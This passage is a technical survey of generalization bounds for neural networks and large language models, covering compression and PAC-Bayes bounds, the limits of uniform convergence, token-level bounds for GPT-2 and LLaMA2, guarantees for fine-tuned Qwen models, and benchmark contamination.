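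This network got 35 percent of its training images wrong, and the bound put its expected error below 96.5 percent. Random guessing is wrong 99.9 percent of the time, so the bound is non-vacuous, but it is too loose to base a decision on. It also depended on a sharper form of the PAC-Bayes inequality. The square-root form allows a gap of 91 percentage points between training error and expected error, which puts the limit at 126 percent.

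Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, compressed networks much further by restricting the training itself. They started with random weights and allowed only changes of the form

new weights = starting weights + P × w

where P here is a fixed random matrix and w is a short list of numbers. Anyone can regenerate the starting weights and the matrix from a random seed, so the description only has to contain w, rounded to a few values. Their best network for MNIST took up 0.38 kilobytes, compared with 6.23 for Zhou and colleagues.

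The table gives the proven limits on the error rate. Every method uses a prior fixed before any training data were seen. Fashion-MNIST contains pictures of clothing, and the two CIFAR collections contain small colour photographs.

| Image collection | Error of random guessing | Limit by Zhou and colleagues' method | Limit by Lotfi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 90% | 46% | 11.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 90% | 91.6% | 32.8% |
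| CIFAR-10 | 90% | 100% | 58.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 99% | 100% | 94.6% |
| ImageNet | 99.9% | 96.5% | 93.5% |

The ImageNet result shows that extreme compression can raise training error. Zhou and colleagues had estimated that an effective size of about 30 KiB would give a sharp bound if the network still classified 90 percent of its training images correctly. Lotfi and colleagues came close to that size, with 46 kilobytes, but the bound fell by only three percentage points. The size and the bound together imply that the compressed network misclassified roughly 70 percent of its training images. The complexity term was modest, and most of the bound came from the training error.

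Lotfi and colleagues also report much lower bounds, such as 16.6 percent for CIFAR-10 and 40.9 percent for ImageNet, which they obtained by using part of the training data to choose the prior and computing the bound on the rest. They show that such a bound is little more than a held-out test, because nearly all the learning happens in choosing the prior.

For CIFAR-10, centring the prior on a network already trained on ImageNet lowered the bound from 58.2 to 35.1 percent. This bound covers only the adaptation to the new task, but it is still a valid guarantee for that task, since the prior doesn't depend on the CIFAR-10 images.

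### What uniform convergence cannot show

Most standard generalization bounds rely on uniform convergence, which means the training loss is close to the expected loss for every model in some set at once. Nagarajan and Kolter constructed cases in which this approach cannot give a useful bound even though the trained model performs well on new data.

Their simplest case is a linear classifier, which multiplies each coordinate of an example by a weight and adds the results. A few coordinates carry a signal that always matches the label. The rest contain random noise, and they far outnumber the training examples. After one step of training, the weights are the sum of all training examples, each multiplied by its label.

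On a training example, the signal then contributes 4 towards the correct answer, and the noise contributes about 32 because the weights contain a copy of it. On a new example, the signal still contributes 4, but the noise contributes almost nothing because random vectors in so many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. The classifier is therefore almost always right.

If we reverse the noise in every training example and leave the signal and label alone, the total becomes 4 − 32 = −28, so the classifier gets every reversed example wrong. Yet this reversed training set was exactly as likely to be drawn as the original.

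A uniform convergence bound can exclude a small share of unlucky training sets, but the excluded sets must be the same for every model. Whichever sets are excluded, some training set and its reversal both remain. The model trained on the original set has an expected error close to 0 but an error of 1 on the reversal, so the bound can't be much below 1. Restricting the set of models doesn't help, because the argument only uses models that training produces, all of which have tiny expected error.

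Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a neural network with 100,000 hidden units, which they trained to tell points on one sphere from points on a slightly larger one. The network did well on new points but failed completely on a set made by moving each training point to the other sphere and switching its label.

The result concerns data that Nagarajan and Kolter designed and training without explicit regularization, such as a penalty on large weights. It covers only two-sided bounds, which limit how far the training loss can lie above or below the expected loss. They also show that PAC-Bayes bounds, which theorists usually state as one-sided, fail in these examples. They conjecture that networks trained on photographs or text behave the same way, but nobody has proved it.

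This counterexample is consistent with the classic theory, in which a class of models is learnable only if uniform convergence holds for it. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) explains that learnability requires success on every distribution of data, while the counterexample concerns one training method on one distribution.

*Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) reports that Negrea and colleagues and Bartlett and colleagues recovered uniform convergence in similar settings, but only by analyzing a substitute model or restricting the problem. In the linear example, setting all the noise weights to zero gives a substitute with few parameters, a small error and a non-vacuous bound. Compression may produce a similar substitute for a real network. Nagarajan and Kolter prove that uniform convergence alone cannot extend such a bound to the original classifier.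 Bazinet and colleagues extend the bound to the original by using additional unlabeled examples to measure how often it and the substitute disagree.

### Bounds that ignore the algorithm or the data

In *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) prove a broader limit that applies to any bound computed from the training set and the trained model. They call such a bound uniformly tight if it is close to the true expected loss for every training algorithm and every data distribution.

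No such bound exists when the number of examples is at most half the VC dimension. Any estimate of the expected error must then sometimes be off by about 1/8 or more, and this happens for at least 49 percent of the combinations of algorithm and distribution, by their count. The reason is easiest to see for a model that fits its training set perfectly. If the class can produce every labelling of the remaining inputs, the same training set is consistent with the model being right about all of them or wrong about many.

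Large networks easily meet the theorem's size condition. If the VC dimension is at least the number of parameters, any network with more than 110,000 parameters meets it on the 55,000 MNIST images. But the theorem concerns tightness across all cases, so it doesn't show that a bound must be loose for a particular network on real photographs. A bound that is off by 1/8 may also be far from vacuous.

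A bound may be tighter if it also takes the training algorithm into account. For example, Hoeffding's inequality gives a tight bound for an algorithm that ignores the data and always returns the same model. But Gastpar and colleagues prove that no bound can be tight on every distribution for an algorithm that learns well. Their example uses parity functions, which indicate whether the number of ones among certain input bits is odd. If an algorithm can learn a suitable subset of these functions from few examples, no bound for it can be within 1/4 of the true error on all distributions. Some neural networks provably learn such a subset.

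Bounds that depend on both the algorithm and the distribution can be tight, and Gastpar and colleagues recommend working on those. They acknowledge that researchers disagree about which published bounds their theorem covers. Either way, compression bounds fit the general picture, because the code is fixed in advance and the bound is small only if training on real data produces models with short descriptions. On shuffled labels, Lotfi and colleagues' bound is 100 percent at every level of compression they tried.

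### Loose bounds as explanations

Zhou and colleagues say most generalization bounds are meant to give qualitative evidence that some property, such as small weights or compressibility, is relevant to generalization. Many theorists never expected their bounds to certify a network. Dziugaite and Roy argue, however, that a bound can't logically explain why a network does well on new data unless the bound is non-vacuous for that network.

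Dziugaite and Roy are right about the logic. If one network's bound is 40 and another's is 60, the theorem allows either network to be the better one. The bounds could still rank the networks correctly, but that would be an empirical regularity, which researchers have to test like any other.

*Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, by Jiang and colleagues, is a large comparison that included more than a dozen published bounds. Gastpar and colleagues recount that none was uniformly tight. According to *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics*, many of the complexity measures were also negatively correlated with generalization, so they tended to rank worse networks above better ones. Dziugaite, Roy and others followed in 2020 with *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, conclude from the two studies that no single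 measure accounts for generalization under every change to the training. They add that such comparisons often check only whether a measure and the network's performance move in the same direction.

Zhang and Louis found that small changes in training could greatly change a complexity measure while barely affecting the network's test error. They trained a standard image network on Fashion-MNIST with two common algorithms, SGD and Adam. With SGD, the path norm started at around 100,000 and fell steadily as the training set grew. With Adam at the same learning rate, it was around 0.1 and had no steady trend. With Adam at a tenth of that learning rate, it started between 100,000 and a million and fell by four orders of magnitude as the training set grew.

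The path norm also kept changing after the network had fitted all its training examples. Zhang and Louis prove that, for a common type of network, changing the training schedule can make the weights grow enormously while the network computes exactly the same function at every step as it would under the original schedule. A complexity measure based on the size of the weights will then increase hugely even though nothing relevant has changed.

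One defence is that a good measure should respond to the choice of training algorithm, because that choice affects generalization. Zhang and Louis accept this only where the network's predictions change. Their evidence rules out the path norm in its usual form as an explanation of generalization. It is less damaging for PAC-Bayes measures, which varied much less under changes in training. But one of the best regarded of these gave nearly the same values for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, which differ greatly in difficulty.

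Compression bounds better match how networks generalize in practice. Lotfi and colleagues found that convolutional networks, which have the layout of an image built into their design, compress better than plain ones on ordinary photographs but lose this advantage when the pixels are shuffled, and the bounds reflect both facts. On CIFAR-10, the bounds were almost the same for networks trained on random batches of examples (74.7 percent) and networks trained on all examples at once (75.3 percent). Lotfi and colleagues infer that the randomness of ordinary training isn't needed to explain why networks generalize. However, their bounds wrongly favour smaller networks, while larger ones usually do better in practice.

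Zhang and Louis doubt that the tightness of these bounds explains much. When they examined the bounds' terms separately, the compressed network's training error was large and rose with the amount of data until it was close to the test error, while the divergence stayed almost flat. They argue that such a bound mainly measures how much the compression damaged the network, and that the original network may have had almost no training error. The figures for ImageNet support them. The flat divergence is weaker evidence because the bound divides it by the number of examples, so the complexity term still shrinks as data are added.

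They prefer a bound based on the functions a network computes instead of its weights. A network with random weights has some tiny probability p of labeling every training example correctly. If Q is the distribution of random networks that do so, the divergence in the PAC-Bayes inequality is exactly ln(1/p). An easier task has a larger p and so a smaller bound. On two-class versions of the three image collections, this bound was close to the actual error, ranked the collections correctly and fell at about the right rate as the training sets grew.

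Nobody can find p by trying random networks, so Zhang and Louis estimate it with a Gaussian process, a simpler statistical model that very wide networks resemble. The bound therefore can't show why one training method works better than another, or what a network gains by learning features from the data. Another limitation is that the bound applies to a random network that fits the training set, not to the particular one somebody trained.

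## Compression bounds for pretrained language models

Researchers have proved non-vacuous compression bounds for language models with up to 70 billion parameters. All these bounds concern pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). Large language models look like the worst case for a compression bound because, without compression, the limit on the gap for the billion-parameter model in the earlier example was 23.5 times larger than the largest possible gap.

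### Whole documents as examples

In *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) describe the first non-vacuous bounds for language models, which several of them had published a few months earlier. Those bounds treat each document as one independent example. The loss on a document is its average negative log-probability, in bits per token.

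This loss has no upper limit, because a model can give the true next token a probability as close to zero as it likes. Hoeffding's inequality needs a limited range, so the researchers smooth the predictions. They mix the model's own probabilities with a uniform guess over the V tokens in its vocabulary:

smoothed probability = (1 − α) × model's probability + α/V

No token's probability can now fall below α/V, and the loss stays within a range of width

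Δ = log₂(1 + (1 − α)V/α)

GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so with α = 0.1, Δ is 18.8 bits. Smoothing then adds at most 0.15 bits to the loss on any token. A larger α narrows the range but makes the predictions worse, so the researchers search for the best value.

If the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, were trained on ten million documents and compressed to 2 bits per parameter, the union-bound formula would still allow a gap of 55 bits, while the loss from uniform guessing is only 15.6 bits. Limiting the gap to 5 bits would require compressing the model to about 255 kilobytes, a thousandth of its size at 16 bits per parameter.

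Nobody can compress a finished model that far without ruining it, so the researchers restricted the training with a method called SubLoRA. It builds on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the starting weights and trains only two thin matrices, whose product is added to them. For a 768 × 768 weight matrix and thin matrices of width 4, this leaves 6,144 numbers to learn instead of 589,824. SubLoRA then uses a fixed random matrix to generate the entries of all the thin matrices from one much shorter list of numbers, as in the 2022 bounds for image networks.

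The resulting bound is non-vacuous, but the model it covers generates incoherent text, such as "The all And one which a more says thought the other". At the document level, LoRA without the extra restriction gave a vacuous bound, and so did every version with enough trainable parameters to generate good text.

### Counting tokens

A text collection contains far more tokens than documents. OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, has about 9 billion tokens, and the larger Amber collection has 1.2 trillion. Hoeffding's inequality doesn't apply directly to tokens because each one depends on those before it.

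Lotfi and colleagues solve this with a martingale, a mathematical model of a fair game. As a fixed model reads the text from left to right, it has an expected loss before each token, averaged over everything that could come next, and an actual loss on the token that appears. Whatever the earlier text was, the difference between the two is zero on average. The running total of these differences therefore behaves like the winnings of a gambler who plays only fair games, even if the gambler chooses each game based on earlier results. Azuma's inequality limits how far such a total can stray from zero. It has the same form as Hoeffding's, and the rest of the derivation is unchanged, so the formula for the gap is the same as before except that m now counts tokens instead of documents. Lotfi and colleagues tighten the bound further by training a small extra output that picks a suitable α for each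 token.

Counting nine billion tokens instead of ten million documents as samples allows a description 900 times as long for the same guarantee. Severe compression then makes the bound worse. For the smallest GPT-2 on OpenWebText, SubLoRA gives a bound of 10.49 bits per token, while LoRA alone gives 7.85. Monarch matrices, which replace each weight matrix with two sparse ones and a reshuffling step between them, give 7.65. The best bound, 7.61, is for a model that writes fluent English, the ordinary pretrained GPT-2 with its weights rounded after training (quantization).

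Uniform guessing is a weak baseline, so Lotfi and colleagues also computed bounds for Markov chains, which predict the next token by counting what followed the last few tokens elsewhere. The best chain uses only the previous token and has a bound of 10.5 bits. A chain that uses the previous four tokens has a bound of 22.4 bits because it has so many counts to store. GPT-2's bound is better than any of the chains' bounds, but a version of GPT-2 limited to the last four tokens already had a bound of 7.9 bits. Extending its context to 1,024 tokens improved the bound by only 0.3 bits, although following an argument or answering a question about a document depends on that longer context.

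The largest models in the study are Meta's LLaMA2 family. Lotfi and colleagues took public versions with weights already quantized to 2, 3 or 4 bits and measured their loss on a sample of tokens from Amber. They didn't know what text Meta had used for training, but the theorem doesn't require that knowledge, because it holds for any model with a short description under a code fixed before the sample is drawn.

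| Model | 2 bits per weight | 3 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 4.28 | 4.35 | 4.49 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 4.52 | 4.76 | 4.96 |
| LLaMA2-70B | 6.14 | 6.77 | 7.33 |
| Uniform guessing | 14.97 | 14.97 | 14.97 |

These are upper limits on the loss in bits per token. Every limit is far below the loss from random guessing, and people can download and run the models. A shorter table in the paper lists 6.39 for the largest model at 2 bits, apparently because of a mix-up with its chat version.

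Larger models have worse guarantees here. At 2 bits per weight, the description of the 70-billion-parameter model is about 0.12 bits per token of data. With Δ at around 18 bits, the formula allows a gap of about 3.6 bits, more than half of the bound. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the gap is only about 1.2 bits. The larger model predicts the text better, but not by enough to offset its larger gap.

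### Old contexts and new tokens

The token-level bound limits an average in which each context, meaning the earlier part of the document, stays exactly as it was in the data and only the next token is drawn afresh. If one document begins "The committee voted to", the guarantee covers the model's predictions of what might have come next in that document. It does not cover contexts that aren't in the data, and nearly every conversation with a user creates a new one.

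Document-level bounds don't have this limitation, because a newly drawn document contains new contexts. The token-level theorem doesn't rule out a model that predicts well after every context in the data and badly after all others. Such a model is implausible, because it would need to recognise over a trillion contexts, and a model with a short description has little room to store them.

In one of their two defenses of the quantity, Lotfi and colleagues used LLaMA2-7B to estimate how varied the next token is after contexts from Amber. They found plenty of variation even hundreds of tokens into a document, so a model can't do well on redrawn tokens just by remembering the ones it saw. This argument is convincing for new tokens, but it doesn't address new contexts.

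They also argue from a correlation. They estimated the bounded quantity for GPT-2 models of four sizes and compared it with published benchmark results. The correlation was 97.9 percent with accuracy and 99.1 percent with perplexity, another measure of prediction. Four models of one family are weak evidence, though, because anything that improves steadily with size would correlate well. The proven limits for the quantized GPT-2 models rise from 7.61 bits for the smallest model to 10.47 for one six times as large, even though benchmark results improve with size.

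In some applications, the old contexts are the ones that matter. Antibody designers often start from a known amino acid sequence and change it at chosen positions. Lotfi and colleagues trained small models on antibody sequences and proved bounds of 1.62 to 2.41 bits per token, compared with 4.86 for random guessing. If the starting sequences come from the training data, the theorem's average is close to what a designer would want to know.

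### Using the typical loss instead of the worst

Azuma's inequality allows for the loss on every token to swing across the full range of 18 bits or so. Actual losses vary much less, since most tokens are fairly predictable and only a few are very surprising. Finzi and colleagues use an inequality of a type that goes back to Freedman, which takes the measured variation into account. Let c be the length of the model's description divided by the number of tokens, in nats (one nat is 1.44 bits). The main terms in their limit on the gap are

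S × √c + c × ln V

where S measures how much the loss varies. Smoothing and the damage from quantization add further terms. In the older bound, the full range of the loss multiplies the square root of c. Here the largest factor, ln V, multiplies c itself, which is much smaller than its square root when the description is short compared with the data.

In the worked example, the model has a training loss of about 2 nats per token, and the bound allows a gap of about 1.8. The expected loss is therefore at most about 3.8 nats, compared with about 11 for uniform guessing over 50,000 tokens. Perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, is the number of equally likely candidates that would be just as hard to choose between. The model's perplexity is about 7 on the training data and guaranteed to be at most about 45 in expectation, compared with 50,000 for uniform guessing.

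A limit of 45 rules out almost all the ways a model could fail to learn language, but it is far above 7. The smallest GPT-2 has perplexities between 29 and 75 on most of the benchmarks that Lotfi and colleagues list. The comparison is rough, because perplexity depends on the text and on how software divides it into tokens, but it suggests that the guarantee would not distinguish a good modern model from a weak one from 2019.

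### Why larger models may get better guarantees

For LLaMA2, the bounds got worse with model size because the amount of data stayed at 1.2 trillion tokens. Finzi and colleagues consider models whose data grow with model size. According to the Chinchilla scaling laws, training on about 20 tokens per parameter makes the best use of a fixed computing budget. At 4 bits per parameter, the model's description therefore takes 0.2 bits per token, regardless of model size.

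The rest of the bound improves with scale. The losses of larger models vary less, and quantizing these models to a given number of bits degrades them less. Finzi and colleagues computed the bound for Pythia, a family of open models in many sizes, with the weights quantized to 4 bits, and found that the proven gap shrank as the models grew.

They also give a reason to expect this to continue. A model with more parameters can store more, but it doesn't necessarily learn proportionally more from its data. One can use the training curve to estimate how much information the model has absorbed, by adding up how far the loss at each step was above the final loss. If this excess falls in proportion to the number of tokens raised to the power −0.3, the absorbed information grows as the number of tokens to the power 0.7, and the amount per token halves with every tenfold increase in data. A code that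 recorded only this information would make c shrink towards zero.

The prediction assumes that developers keep to the Chinchilla ratio, that training curves keep their present shape at larger sizes, and that a code with the estimated length exists. For small models, ordinary quantization gives shorter descriptions than that code would, and Finzi and colleagues put the crossover at around 20 to 30 billion parameters.

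Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Requential Coding* that this kind of estimate is not rigorous, because it includes no way to compress and rebuild the model. Their method provides one. A student model generates many batches of training text, in an order fixed by a random seed. A stronger teacher model, trained on real data, picks one batch, the student trains on it, and the process repeats. Anyone who has the seed and the list of chosen batch numbers can rerun the student's training and get the same model without the teacher.

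The list is short because the student's predictions already mostly match the teacher's. When the two models agree, almost any batch will do, and recording the choice takes very few bits. When they differ, recording it takes about KL(teacher‖student) bits in expectation, plus a small overhead. The total therefore depends on how much the student had to learn, and is about 1 bit per parameter for compute-optimal language models.

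Qiu and colleagues use this code to obtain the tightest bounds so far for models with a billion parameters. These bounds are tighter than those from 4-bit quantization, even assuming that quantization does no damage. The proven gap shrinks as a power of model size, as Finzi and colleagues had predicted. For a model with 247 million parameters trained on OpenWebText, it is as low as 0.26 nats. A gap of that size multiplies the perplexity by 1.3, compared with six for a gap of 1.8 nats.

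Writing out the code can be impractically slow, since finding a suitable batch may take about 2^KL attempts. But the bound requires only the code's length, which Qiu and colleagues calculate by sampling each batch directly from the teacher. This takes about 2.3 times as much computing as ordinary training. The guarantee covers the student, which is trained on the teacher's text, but not the teacher, which is trained on real data. In their experiments, the student's loss stayed close to the teacher's.

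### A bound from sparse features

In *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs*, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026) try to avoid describing a model's weights. They use a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. They run text through the model, record which features ever become active, and build a substitute model that can use only those features. Their bound depends on the information needed to specify this set of features instead of the weights.

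They tested GPT-2 Small and Google's Gemma-2B on 70,000 sequences of 32 tokens each. The bound was 14.84 bits per token for GPT-2, compared with 15.62 for uniform random guessing, and 13.60 for Gemma, compared with 17.97. The guarantee for GPT-2 seems too weak to affect any decision. It limits perplexity to 29,000, which means that predicting the next token is no harder than choosing among 29,000 equally likely candidates, out of a vocabulary of 50,000.

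Their breakdown of the bound, from a run with almost identical totals, shows where the looseness comes from.

| Part of the bound, in bits per token | GPT-2 Small | Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Measured loss of the substitute model | 7.35 | 6.39 |
| Difference between the model and its substitute | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| Text that needs features outside the pool | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| Choice of pool | 6.96 | 6.49 |
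| Total, with a small statistical allowance | 14.86 | 13.60 |

The measured loss is high partly because the sequences are so short and partly because α is 0.5, which can add a full bit to the loss on each token. Almost all of the rest of the bound is the penalty for choosing the pool, and most of that penalty is avoidable. GPT-2's pool contains 24,390 of the dictionary's 24,576 features, so choosing the pool amounts to choosing which 186 features to leave out, and there are relatively few ways to do that. The bound uses a standard estimate of the number of possible pools, which is very crude when the pool is almost the whole dictionary. An exact count would reduce the penalty to about 1.5 bits and the whole bound to about 9.4. The pool also came from separate text, so the theorem could omit the penalty entirely.

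Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal acknowledge that applying Hoeffding's inequality directly to the frozen model would give a tighter bound. With 70,000 fresh sequences, that bound would be less than 0.1 bits above the measured loss. They prefer their own bound because it links generalization to the structure of the model's internal activity. This reason is hard to accept because the pool includes over 99 percent of the dictionary, and the amount it adds to the bound comes mainly from a loose estimate.

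### Next-token loss and behaviour

If a limit on next-token loss is well below what a Markov chain can achieve, the model must have learned a good deal of grammar and some facts. But the loss is an average, which can hide serious failures. With smoothing, the worst possible loss on a token is about 13 nats. The limit of 3.8 nats in Finzi and colleagues' example would therefore allow a model to do as well as in training in 84 percent of contexts and as badly as possible in the other 16 percent. Even a limit only 0.26 nats above the training loss would allow the worst possible loss in about 2 percent of contexts.

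Tighter bounds on average loss won't help detect rare failures. If a model goes wrong in one context in a million, its average loss rises by about 0.00001 nats. Even a company that knows the average exactly can't learn from it whether its model might occasionally help someone build a weapon.

The loss also measures how well a model imitates text, whether or not the text is accurate. A model that predicted its training data perfectly would continue a page of medical quackery with more quackery, just as it would continue a page of sound medical advice correctly. Low loss means that the model is good at predicting what people tend to write, which makes it more capable of both helpful and harmful behaviour.

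The bounds cover predictions made when the preceding text comes from the data. When a model answers a question, each token it produces becomes part of the context for the next one, and an early mistake can lead it into text unlike anything in the data. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds limit only the token-by-token generalization gap, and that the quality of generated text may be more relevant than next-token loss.

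Meta trained a chat version of each LLaMA2 model to hold conversations, and the chat versions have worse bounds than the originals. At 2 bits per weight, chat training raises the bound for the smallest model from 4.28 to 4.54 bits, and it raises the bounds for the two larger models by about as much. Lotfi and colleagues conclude that chat training hurts next-token prediction. Someone who chose between the two versions of a model by their bounds would therefore pick the one that is worse at conversation.

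The guarantee covers only the compressed model, and compression can also change behaviour. Lotfi and colleagues trained small GPT-2 models on number sequences, some random and some following simple rules. As they quantized the models more coarsely, the models lost the random sequences much sooner than the rule-based ones. Similarly, a language model at 2 bits per weight may still produce grammatical text but lose facts that the original could reproduce.

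Most models in use have been trained further after pretraining, and a bound on the pretrained model doesn't apply to the final model. Developers can describe only what the later training changed, which makes the description far shorter. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) does this for small adapters added to a frozen model.

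## Bounds for fine-tuned models and for models left unchanged

Fine-tuning is easier to bound than pretraining because the description only has to contain the change to the base model, provided developers fixed that model before they saw the fine-tuning data. A full model with 4 billion parameters at 4 bits each takes 16 billion bits to describe. With 450,000 training examples, the union-bound formula would then allow a gap about 110 times the largest possible gap. If the change takes 8,000 bits, the formula allows a gap of about 8 percentage points.

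Zhu and colleagues used this approach for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, now a standard way to train models for mathematics and programming. The model writes answers to a prompt, a program checks them, and training makes the correct ones more likely. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters. The guarantee is a lower limit on the fine-tuned model's expected accuracy on new prompts, a measure much closer to what users care about than next-token loss.

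### Separating the randomness from the model

A language model samples each token at random, so it may answer the same prompt correctly once and wrongly the next time. The chance of a correct answer depends on the model's weights. This dependence is a problem for the union bound, which requires all the randomness to come from a source shared by every model.

Zhu and colleagues avoid this problem with the Gumbel-max trick. At each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score. Software adds an independent random number from the Gumbel distribution to each score and picks the token with the highest total. This selects each token with the same probability as ordinary sampling. But the random numbers don't depend on the model, so one could draw them all in advance. The prompt, the random numbers and the fine-tuned weights then determine the answer, and Hoeffding's inequality applies.

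Let m be the number of training prompts and C the length in bits of the description of the change. Running the model on every prompt would be expensive, so Zhu and colleagues measured accuracy on m₀ = 4,096 randomly chosen training prompts, with n = 64 answers to each. With probability at least 1 − δ, the expected accuracy is at least the measured accuracy minus

(1 + 1/√n) × √( (C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(3/δ)) / 2m ) + √( ln(3/δ) / 2m₀ )

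The 1/√n accounts for the random answers, and the last term accounts for the choice of 4,096 prompts. At 95 percent confidence, the last term is 2.2 percentage points.

### A large teacher and a tiny student

The formula includes the length of the final description but not how the model was found. Zhu and colleagues could therefore first train a teacher with an ordinary LoRA adapter, even though that adapter is far too large for a useful bound. They then trained a much smaller student to imitate the teacher. The student generated its own answers and received feedback on every token, based on the teacher's probabilities.

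The student's adapter changes 249 weight matrices in the base model, with only 16 trainable numbers for each. These numbers set the proportions of a mixture of 16 fixed random matrices, and the frozen weights determine how the mixture changes the model. Zhu and colleagues rounded each of the 3,984 trainable numbers to one of five values.

The student kept 84 to 97 percent of the teacher's accuracy, and its description was on average almost 15,000 times shorter. Training the tiny adapter on the rewards without a teacher lowered the guaranteed accuracy by 15 percent on average. Even the smallest ordinary LoRA adapter gave a vacuous bound for this base model.

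The guaranteed accuracy was 9 to 51 percentage points above the base model's measured accuracy, and 6 to 11 points below the student's.

One can estimate the adapter's size from the penalty it causes. Zhu and colleagues report a penalty of 7 to 8 points for generalizing to new prompts in the three domains with about 440,000 to 505,000 prompts. Ignoring the small terms, the adapter's size in bits, C, is 2m times the square of the penalty, divided by ln 2. This gives 6,200 to 9,300 bits, or about one kilobyte.

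Their appendix lists the actual lengths. The last two columns of the table apply the formula to those lengths.

| Domain | Training prompts | Adapter, in bits | Penalty for the adapter | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 | 7.7 points | 10.9 points |
| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 | 4.9 points | 7.7 points |
| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 | 5.4 points | 8.3 points |
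| Database queries | 2,544,390 | 7,987 | 3.3 points | 6.0 points |

The estimate is right for mathematics, but the adapters for programming and general knowledge are about half as long as estimated. Most of their numbers round to the same value near zero, so each number takes less than one bit on average. The reported 7 to 8 points for these two domains probably include the sampling terms. The total penalties match the published range of 6 to 11 points.

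### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee applies to the student, but a company that wanted the highest accuracy would deploy the teacher. If the teacher's description is 15,000 times longer, the formula allows a gap of around nine for mathematics, which guarantees nothing because the gap cannot exceed one. The result also covers only one model size. Zhu and colleagues note that deployed models are often orders of magnitude larger, and that nobody has shown that such short adapters preserve accuracy at those sizes.

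The new prompts must also come from the same distribution as the training prompts. This is a serious restriction for the database task, in which the model turns an English question into an SQL query. The 2.5 million questions concern only 16,583 databases, about 150 per database. The bound can cover new questions about those databases, but a company would want to use the model on its own database. If we count databases instead of questions as independent examples, the penalty for the adapter rises from 3 points to about 41.

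Some of the gains over the base model may come from learning the answer format. The base model solved only about 5 percent of the database tasks, which seems to explain the 51-point lead there. The checking program accepts an answer only inside a particular pair of tags, so a model that writes correct queries in the wrong format gets no credit. Mathematics and general knowledge share a different format, in which the model must put its final answer in a box. The largest improvement from one domain to another was between these two, where a student trained on mathematics had a guaranteed accuracy on general knowledge 25.9 points above the base model's. The guarantee is just as valid if the gains come from learning the format, but it is weaker evidence that the model learned to reason better.

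The student was trained for 200 steps of 64 prompts each, so training used at most 12,800 prompts. Hundreds of thousands of unused prompts were available for a held-out test, which would have had a much smaller penalty.

### Had the base model already seen the prompts?

The short description is valid only if the base model was fixed independently of the training prompts. Pretraining uses large amounts of text from the internet, and the sources of these prompts were public before Qwen3.5 came out in February 2026. If the base model memorized some of the answers, a short adapter could be enough to make it recite them, and the formula would not account for the information stored in the base model.

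The guarantee could then be false. Suppose the student answers 60 percent of the mathematics prompts correctly, but gets a third of those right only because the base model had memorized the answers. Its accuracy on new prompts would be about 40 percent, while the formula would guarantee at least 49 percent.

Earlier Qwen models had evidently seen public mathematics problems. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60 percent of each problem in MATH-500, a standard collection. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6 percent of cases and correctly answered 53.6 percent of the incomplete problems. For Llama3.1-8B, a Meta model of similar size, the figures were 3.8 and 2.4 percent. The Qwen model completed none of the problems in a collection published after Qwen2.5.

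Wu and colleagues also trained the Qwen model with random rewards, which contain no information about the right answers. Its accuracy on MATH-500 still rose noticeably. On freshly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards reliably improved its accuracy. This suggests that fine-tuning can bring out memorized answers without teaching the model anything about the task. However, part of the gain on MATH-500 came from adapting to the prompt format.

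Similar evidence exists for the next generation. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) gave Qwen3-14B-Base the first 80 percent of each problem. The model answered 58.2 percent of the MATH-500 problems but none from a 2025 competition. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) used a different test, which flags an example as memorized if the model is less likely to predict it when shown other examples from the same collection. For Qwen3-4B, the test flagged 45.9 percent of the MATH collection.

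None of these tests is conclusive. The second one also flagged 14.9 percent of MATH for Pythia-1.4B, whose training text is older than MATH. *How Much Is Left Matters* (2026) concerns false positives and false negatives in tests that use incomplete prompts. The tested models were also older than Qwen3.5-4B, and the test collections were not the full sets of prompts that Zhu and colleagues used. But the problem persists. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes a base model, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, that reproduced test questions its prompt did not contain.

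Without evidence that Qwen3.5-4B was independent of the prompts, the result is best read as conditional on that independence. Researchers could satisfy the condition by using prompts written after the base model's release. They could also generate problems at random, as Wu and colleagues did with arithmetic, but the guarantee would then cover only problems of that kind.

### Bounding one model through another

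The disagreement method of Bazinet and colleagues extends a bound on a simpler model, the surrogate, to the unmodified model that people would prefer to use, the target. Whenever the target gives a wrong answer, either the surrogate is also wrong or the two models disagree. Therefore

error of the target ≤ error of the surrogate + rate of disagreement

Measuring disagreement requires only unlabelled examples that the target wasn't trained on. An exact calculation for repeated yes-or-no trials turns the measured rate into an upper limit. In an experiment with handwritten digits, one to two thousand unlabelled examples were enough for a stable result.

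The table shows bounds that use compressed surrogates and hold with 99 percent confidence. The two language models classified Amazon reviews as positive or negative. The Huber loss ranges from 0 to 0.18 and grows as the model gives the correct class a lower probability.

| Target model | Quantity | Measured on test data | Bound for the surrogate | Bound for the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, MNIST | Error rate | 0.50% | 2.45% | 3.45% |
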